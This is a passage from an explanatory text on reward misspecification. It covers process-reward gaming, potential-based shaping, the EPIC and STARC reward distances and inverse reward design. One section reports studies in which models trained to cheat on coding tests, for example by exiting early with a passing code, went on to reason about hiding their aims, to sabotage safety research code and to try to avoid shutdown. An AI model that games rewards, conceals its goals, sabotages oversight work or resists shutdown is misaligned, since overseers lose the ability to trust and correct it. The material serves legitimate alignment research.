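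The model began to add short steps with no content, some only a single word or emoji. In one solution, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while some of the later filler scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even these low scores were above zero, so each one raised the total, which reached 146. As with the bicycle, nothing ever lowered the reward. After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.2% of the test problems, down from 24.9% before training. A model trained only on final answers solved 30.6%.

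Later work ran into the same problem. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, added up step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. Their model learned to write introductory thoughts about the problem, which scored well, without solving it. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found that rewards rose while solutions became longer, more repetitive and less accurate. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques kept repeating the same one, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

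Averaging the scores creates different loopholes. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that included the share of steps marked correct. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step has a share of 0.75. If the model splits the three correct steps into thirty, the share rises to 30/31, or about 0.97, even though the mistake is still there. Models learned to split their work into needless sub-steps. When Rahman and colleagues instead divided each step's score by the number of steps, models put everything into a single step.

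### Differences and minimums

One remedy is to reward the change in score. Let pₖ be the score of the solution after step k. If the reward for step k is pₖ − pₖ₋₁, the scores in between cancel, as they do for any potential, and the total for n steps is pₙ − p₀. A filler step that leaves the score at 0.9 earns nothing. If a mistake lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4 and a correction restores it, the model loses 0.5 and then gains 0.5. The correction has a positive reward, and Bahrpeyma stresses that single steps around a loop can also have positive rewards under potential-based shaping. But the model cannot increase its total by repeating the mistake and correction, just as the bicycle could not have increased its total by circling if its reward had come from a potential.

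However, the final score pₙ remains in the sum, and by Grześ's argument it can affect which solution is best unless the potential is zero at the end. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), for example, the differences add up to the scorer's rating of the finished response, so the scorer can influence which response gets the highest reward. Common training methods also depart from the theorem's assumptions. *TACO* (2026) describes a system that rewards a model for using a tool if its answer is more likely to be correct afterwards. The reward is a difference in potential, but the training method rescales rewards within groups of solutions, so the paper presents the theorem as support for the design and not as a guarantee.

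Gao and colleagues instead rewarded each step with its own score minus the next step's score. These rewards add up to the score of the first step, so filler again adds nothing. A solution can still gain from a high-scoring opening, however, so this is not potential-based shaping. They combined it with a cap that subtracted a threshold from every score and replaced any positive result with zero. The model then solved 31.4% of the test problems, compared with 30.6% for training on final answers alone, so the step scores no longer did harm but added little.

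Cheng and colleagues instead score a solution by its worst step, so adding steps can't raise the score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their sum is 2.0 and their minimum is 0.3. Adding ten filler steps at 0.2 each would double the sum but lower the minimum to 0.2. When a model was trained with this rule and without known answers, its average result on five mathematics tests rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

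After 270 updates, though, the model started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step without taking into account whether anything follows, so a harmless remark can score well even when it is the entire answer. An answer with very few steps is also unlikely to contain a bad one. Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

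In Zhang and colleagues' method, no step can receive a positive reward. Their scorer estimates h, the probability that a step is the one that makes the right answer unreachable, and the reward is log(1 − h). A step with no risk gets 0 and a step with a 10% risk gets about −0.105, so adding steps can't raise the total reward. A model trained with this reward, without known answers, solved 77.8% of one set of test problems, compared with 71.6% for ordinary step scores, and its solutions did not become repetitive.

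Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal behaviour under a task reward unchanged. But when they train without known answers, there is no task reward, so this guarantee does not apply. The rewards for a solution add up to the logarithm of the scorer's estimated probability that the solution is right. If the scorer overrates some kind of wrong solution, training will favour that kind.

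### Scorers outside their training data

In mathematics, a learned scorer can work well as a reward. Rahman and colleagues trained one to check each step and then give a single verdict on the whole solution. Models trained on that verdict averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for models trained on known answers.

Scorers also work on some unfamiliar problems. Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on two collections of mathematics questions and used them to guide a search for solutions to questions from a third, Gaokao2023. When the number of candidates in the search increased from 4 to 100, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.8% with an ordinary step scorer and from 39.8% to 48.4% with their own scorer.

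Applying a scorer to a new subject does more harm. Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *VersaPRM* that scorers trained on mathematics did poorly on other subjects. On law questions, using a mathematical scorer to weight the votes among a model's answers improved on a simple majority vote by 1.3%, compared with 7.9% for a scorer trained on many subjects.

Training can lead a model to produce solutions unlike any in the scorer's training data, even when the subject stays the same. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, their model began to write very long, repetitive solutions that an automatic check of the final answer still accepted. The scorer's training data contained no such repetition, and it did not penalise these solutions. Training collapsed within five updates after they first appeared. Gao and colleagues' scorers had also been good at picking the best of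 several ordinary solutions, but the step scorer still rewarded emoji. Testing a scorer on ordinary solutions is therefore a poor guide to how it will score the strange ones that training on its score may produce.

### Does learned reward hacking spread?

Learning to exploit a flawed reward may also change how a model behaves in tasks that don't use that reward. The policy carries over to those tasks rather than the reward, because the model keeps the parameters that training changed.

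In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit early with a code that the testing software counted as a pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on safety tests unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Further safety training on ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

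The spread depended on how the researchers presented the cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as readily but showed far less misconduct elsewhere. This suggests that the model already associated cheating with other bad behaviour, and that training it to cheat strengthened the rest.

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, found a related effect without reinforcement learning. They trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a crude grading rule. The models then cheated in new settings, and one, GPT-4.1, also gave some dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

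Both experiments made cheating unusually easy to learn. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose coding tasks they knew to be vulnerable and told the model how to cheat, while Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of cheating. The results show that the spread can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

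## What can designers and agents do about a reward that may not fit?

In most of the cases so far, the fault became apparent only after an agent had trained on the reward. Designers can look for some faults earlier by comparing the reward with a better one or by training a new agent on it as a test. They can also build agents that treat a written reward as evidence about the intended goal rather than as its definition.

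### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the agent may do badly because of the learning algorithm rather than the reward, or may do well at first and then fail when the environment changes. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the program learns the order A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward still goes to A, but if A is out of reach in a new environment, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

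Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the rewards themselves. Simply subtracting one from the other would not work, because two rewards can have very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a potential-based term. Their measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first converts each reward R to a standard form:

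C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions the designer chooses. If someone adds a potential to R, the changes inside the expectation cancel the change outside it.

For example, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. A second designer adds shaping based on a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. With γ = 0.9 and both rooms equally likely in the random draws, the original and shaped rewards have the same standard form.

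| Step | Original reward | Reward with the potential | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the correlation, so differences of scale do not affect the distance either.

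Comparing rewards directly can expose differences that watching an agent would miss. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid, "Path" and "Cliff", that have the same best route if every move succeeds. The distance between the two rewards is 0.27. On a slippery floor, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4, while the best policy for Path does not.

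Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several learned rewards were from the true one, trained new agents on each, and repeated the training in a maze with the wall in a different place. They included "Mirage", a reward designed to make the measure misleading. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

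| Reward | Distance, steps from random exploration | Distance, random and expert steps | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
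| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, a small distance went with good results in both mazes. Mirage had the smallest distance when the sample came from random exploration, which rarely reached the remote spot, yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as any. Its distance was larger only when the sample mixed random steps with an expert's, because paths in that mixture often went round the wall and then wandered. The distance therefore depends on which steps the sample includes, and a designer who does not know the next building may not know which to include.

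Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from using the wrong reward falls to zero as the distance between the two rewards does, even under new dynamics, but the guarantee is loose. For a 3 × 3 grid with four actions, γ = 0.95, rewards of size 1 and an even sample of all conceivable steps, the bound on the loss can be as high as 103,680 times the distance. No policy in that grid can lose more than 40, so the distance would have to be below about 0.0004 for the bound to guarantee anything.

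### Adding the dynamics

EPIC evaluates rewards on steps between random pairs of states, many of which no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on such steps, because they lie outside its training data, and proposes a distance that takes the dynamics into account. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show that impossible steps can still affect that distance. Their own family of measures, STARC (standardised reward comparison), has three steps:

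1. Pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and calculate its value function V^π under the reward R. Then replace the reward for taking action a in state s with E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s), where the average is over the next states S′ that the dynamics produce.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares, unless it is zero everywhere.
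3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

Shaping a reward with a potential Φ lowers V^π by exactly Φ, so the first step removes the shaping. Averaging over next states also removes S′-redistribution, the kind of change that cannot be detected from demonstrations. The second step removes differences of scale.

In the earlier example of two rewards with the same average, one reward gave 1 for outcomes A and B, the other gave 2 for A and 0 for B, and a second action gave 0.5 under both. When the first action leads to A or B with equal probability, a random choice between the actions is worth 0.75 under either reward. The first step of STARC therefore gives 0.25 and −0.25 for both rewards, so the distance between them is 0.

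Now suppose the first action always leads to B. The first reward still gives 0.25 and −0.25. Under the second reward, the actions are worth 0 and 0.5 and a random policy is worth 0.25, so the results are −0.25 and 0.25. After the second step, the distance is 2, the maximum for this measure. The same two rewards are equivalent in one building and opposite in the other, so the distance depends on which building's dynamics the designer supplies.

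For given dynamics, Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove an upper limit on the damage. If a policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the second reward, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the expected return under the first reward, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for that environment. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible policies, which puts the loss in proportion. A loss of 1 is serious if that gap is 1.1, however large the individual rewards are. EPIC has no guarantee of this form.

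There is also a matching lower limit, because some pair of policies always loses at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for safety, and any other measure with these two properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss. A STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring size and distance. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and the same reward with a potential added was 0.90, when the true distance is 0. The estimate for an opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked five rewards in the expected order, but the distances were unreliable.

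Skalse and colleagues do not see the dependence on dynamics as a serious limitation, because a program can use sample steps from the environment where the agent will work to estimate the distance. Collecting those steps requires access to the environment, which someone choosing a reward for an unfamiliar building may not have.

Both measures also need a second reward for comparison, and the true reward is seldom available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. But if all the methods learned from the source task, where the charger is at the door, their rewards could agree and all be wrong for the next building.

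A designer can also compare how a reward ranks whole trajectories with a domain expert's preferences, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), an expert judged 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, without seeing any scores. Such a comparison can reveal errors only in the kinds of behaviour the clips show. In the charger example, the clips would have to include a robot walking in and out of the room in the target building.

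### Training a new agent on the old reward

In the maze experiment, adversarial IRL trained an agent alongside each reward. Those agents did well, with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards in the same maze got −27.3 and −30.7. A learned reward can therefore fail with a new agent even when the environment stays the same.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied how well rewards learned from preferences train new agents. Their program alternated between training one agent, the sampler, and updating the reward from comparisons of clips of the sampler's behaviour. They generated these comparisons from a known true reward. They then froze the learned reward, trained new agents on it from scratch and measured their return under the true reward.

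One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run. McKinney and colleagues varied the amount of sampler training. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward, making 50 agents per amount. More sampler training improved the samplers but made the new agents worse, although the number of comparisons stayed the same.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the choice of clips caused this. With 8 million training steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. A reward learned mostly from good running may give little guidance to a new agent that has not yet learned to move.

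In another task, a 20 × 20 grid had two halves joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the "inside" half. The samplers mostly stayed in that half, so the program had little data about the other one and sometimes gave its cells a high reward by mistake. Across 20 repetitions, some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

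When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The networks made different mistakes outside their training data, so averaging reduced the wrongly high rewards. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have shown that averaging helped the new agents.

These tasks had simple true rewards, and the causes may differ in larger systems. In a third, smaller grid, longer sampler training eventually increased the EPIC distance from the true reward without making the new agents perform worse, so a distance measure and a retraining test can give different results. With a transferred reward, there is no true reward to score the new agents' behaviour, so someone would also have to judge it.

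### Rewards that fit one algorithm or one layout

Even the result of a retraining test may apply only to the algorithm that trains the new agent. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% had used trial and error. They studied what this can lead to in a grid game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent scores for every step on which it is not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward for this game has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

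Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. With a set of 107 rewards, most pairs of learning algorithms also gave nearly unrelated rankings. A reward tuned for one algorithm may therefore be a poor choice for another, even in the same task.

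Next, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning had an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the game. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

Many of the submitted rewards also failed in some layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards favoured the right behaviour, but with them in opposite corners only 14 did. One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.5 per step. If it goes to eat, it can get 1 per step, but it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step and then has to walk back. Going back and forth earns roughly 0.62 per step if the food is three moves away and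 0.38 if it is nine. At nine moves, the best policy is therefore to stay at the water and never eat, so distance alone can change which policy is best, as it did with the charger.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how people chose the reward values. Most (83%) rated how good it was to be in each state, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Almost everyone (97%) added rewards for partial progress, although the available algorithms could learn the game from its score alone.

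Language models can now do the trial and error, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated how fully each had done its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26).

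On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents scored above 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. An assistive robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. These results show that a search can find a reward that passes the available test and still misses the goal, though a study with only two raters cannot establish how common such behaviour is. The researchers recommend giving a model that judges videos any relevant information the videos don't show, such as speed or contact force.

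### A reward as evidence about the goal

All these tests take place before use, so they can miss situations nobody thought to include. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) approach the problem from the agent's side. They assume that a designer writes a reward for a particular environment and checks that it works there. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but weak evidence about anything the environment did not contain.

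Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let v be the weights the designer wrote, w the weights that would express the intended goal, and M the environment the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

The terms have the following meanings:

- φ(v) lists the average total of each feature when an agent trained on v acts in M.
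- w·φ(v) multiplies each total by its intended weight and adds them up, which gives the true return of that agent.
- β is a measure of the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks weights at random, and a large β means that the designer nearly always picks weights that work well in M.
- Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(u)) over all the weights u the designer could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

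By Bayes' rule, the probability that w is the intended reward, given that the designer wrote v, is proportional to P(v | w, M) × P(w), where P(w) is the agent's prior probability for w. Computing Z(w) is slow because it requires a plan for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation is to work out how an agent trained on v would behave in M and treat that behaviour as β expert demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning.

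### Why the robot goes round the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and tests the reward on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then works on maps that are 5% lava, which the designer forgot about.

No route in the design environment crosses lava, so the lava total in φ(v) is zero whatever the designer writes. The intended weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the formula and in every term of Z(w), so it has no effect on P(v | w, M). If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights are independent, its belief about lava doesn't change, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0.

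Suppose a robot initially considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the weight for a cell of lava, and each step adds −1 to the reward. A straight route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes eight steps. A robot that takes the written weight of 0 literally gets a total reward of −4 for the straight route and −8 for the detour, so it crosses the lava.

Uncertainty alone does not change the robot's choice, because the average of the three possible weights is also 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by the worst of the rewards it still considers possible. The straight route is then worth −14 and the detour still −8, so the robot takes the detour.

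They ran four versions of the experiment and measured how often the robot's route touched lava:

| Version | What the robot could detect | What went wrong with the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A separate signal for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava was arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Signals from two sensors that always agreed during design | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
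| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no signal for lava | The designer fitted a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target only |
| Classifier | The output of a program that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target | The program had to give lava one of those labels |

In the first two versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided the problem, while the literal one often did not. With two sensors, a reward that relies on either one produces the same behaviour in the design environment, so the cautious robot treats both rewards as possible and heads for a target that both sensors recognise. Results with raw observations were similar to those in the first two versions. The classifier version was much harder for every method because the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

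The same reasoning would help with the charger at the door. In that building, the robot always reached the charger on the step that took it into the room, so the written reward of 2 for entering and 10 for charging shows only that the two together are worth having. A reward of 12 for entering and 0 for charging would fit equally well, as would 0 for entering and 12 for charging. In the building where the charger is five steps further in, walking in and out forever is worth 63 if the 12 is for entering and 0 if it is for charging. Going to the charger is worth 12 in the first case and 7.1 in the second. Going to the charger is therefore the better choice by worst case, because it is worth at least 7.1, while walking in and out could be worth 0.

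### Problems with the method

This solution works only if the candidate rewards include at least a good approximation of the intended one, so the agent needs a feature for reaching the charger. If it could detect only which room it was in, no candidate would distinguish charging from standing beside the charger, and being more cautious would not make the agent charge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue values and probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants.

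The agent must also know which environment the designer had in mind. If it wrongly believes that the design environment contained lava, it will treat an arbitrary weight on lava as a deliberate choice. Designers could reduce this risk by storing the test environments with the reward, but an old reward that many people have adjusted may have no such record.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many of the experts' rewards were right for some layouts and wrong for others. But five of the 30 were wrong even in the easiest layouts, and many errors came from a shared habit of rating states one at a time. The method's formula allows for random mistakes by the designer but not for a consistent bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest more realistic models of designers' errors as future work.

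Another problem with choosing by the worst case is that adding a constant to every option's value under one candidate reward can reverse the choice. Suppose one candidate gives 5 for action 1 and 3 for action 2, and a second gives 0 and 1. The worst cases are 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, so the agent picks action 2. If we add 10 to both values under the second candidate, action 2 still scores 1 higher than action 1 under that candidate, but the worst cases are now 5 and 3, so the agent picks action 1.

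The agent therefore needs a common reference point for all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the best one set the value of typical behaviour in the design environment to zero under every candidate. They attribute this to the similarity between their design and test maps, so another reference point might work better for a very different building. Liu and colleagues' method also chooses by the worst case, training an agent against the worst true reward that still correlates with the proxy. It gets its candidates from an assumed correlation instead of a design environment.

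A cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unknown cell contained a pot of gold, the robot would still go around it. In a building where almost everything is new, it might do nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution is to have the agent ask the designer.

### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose which questions to ask the designer. In its example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best training flight, which costs $7 and has no stops. The program never chose an overnight flight by mistake during training, so Alice didn't add a penalty for them, and the program later buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

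Ordinary inverse reward design can't correct this, since it learns only that the $7 flight was best. Mindermann and colleagues' program instead offers Alice a choice between two rewards, one that leads to an $8 daytime flight and one that leads to a $6 overnight flight. Neither is the best flight. If the two have the same number of stops, the overnight flight is as bad for Alice as paying $9 and the daytime flight as bad as paying $8, so she picks the reward that leads to the daytime flight. The program learns that the overnight penalty matters more than the $2 difference in price.

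Asking a designer to compare rewards, including inferior ones, can reveal much more than asking only for the best one. If the designer never makes mistakes, choosing the best of four rewards has four possible answers, while comparing them in pairs can establish any of 24 complete rankings. The program selects the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also ask the designer to set a few of a reward's weights with the others fixed, which may be easier than comparing two complete rewards.

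In tests on flight shopping and a 10 × 10 grid, as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. However, the designers were simulated, and their answers followed the same model of human error that the program used to interpret them. Real designers might be less consistent.

Every question also concerned a single training environment. If that environment has no lava, the weight a candidate reward puts on lava does not affect behaviour, so comparing candidates cannot reveal the intended weight. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them into one estimate of the intended reward. A designer could write one reward for a charger at the door and another for a charger five steps in, without finding a single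 rule that works for both.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the agent keep asking questions after it has started work. The agent groups the environments it encounters into batches, and a person answers the same question separately for each environment in a batch. The agent plans cautiously until it has the answers. Liampas reports that this method learned the intended reward more efficiently and accurately than the earlier methods, and adapted quickly when new features appeared. However, it takes more of the person's time, and the agent has to notice that a feature is new before it can ask about it.

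### Which remedy suits which cause

Each remedy deals with a particular source of error, so a designer needs some idea of the cause before choosing one.

| Cause | Remedy | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can earn an extra reward repeatedly by going in circles | Give the extra reward the form of a potential, and keep the task reward | A wrong task reward, slow learning, or accidents during training |
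| One label covers situations that need different treatment | Use a finer abstraction, such as a marker for "charger reached" or "bonus already paid" | Differences that nobody has thought of |
| Several possible goals earn the same reward in the source task | Vary the source tasks, for example by moving the charger or changing the floor | Anything that none of the source tasks contains |
| A reward works only with the agent or algorithm used to develop it | Train new agents on it, with more than one algorithm and in the target environment | The fault itself, since a test only reveals it |
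| The design environment left some weights undetermined | Ask the designer to compare rewards or set the missing weights | Goals that no candidate reward can express, and mistaken answers |

Some of these remedies work against each other. A finer abstraction can keep the agent from treating different situations alike, but it also adds features whose weights the source tasks may not determine, which leaves the designer with more questions to answer. It may also rely on details that the next building does not have. More varied source tasks determine some of those weights without the designer's input, but someone has to build or find the extra environments.

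Retraining in the target environment is the most direct check, but an agent tries many bad actions while training, so a real robot could do damage. A simulator avoids this danger only if it reproduces the dynamics that make the new building different. If nobody knows those dynamics yet, the remaining options are for the agent to plan cautiously and ask questions during use, and both work only if it can detect that something has changed.
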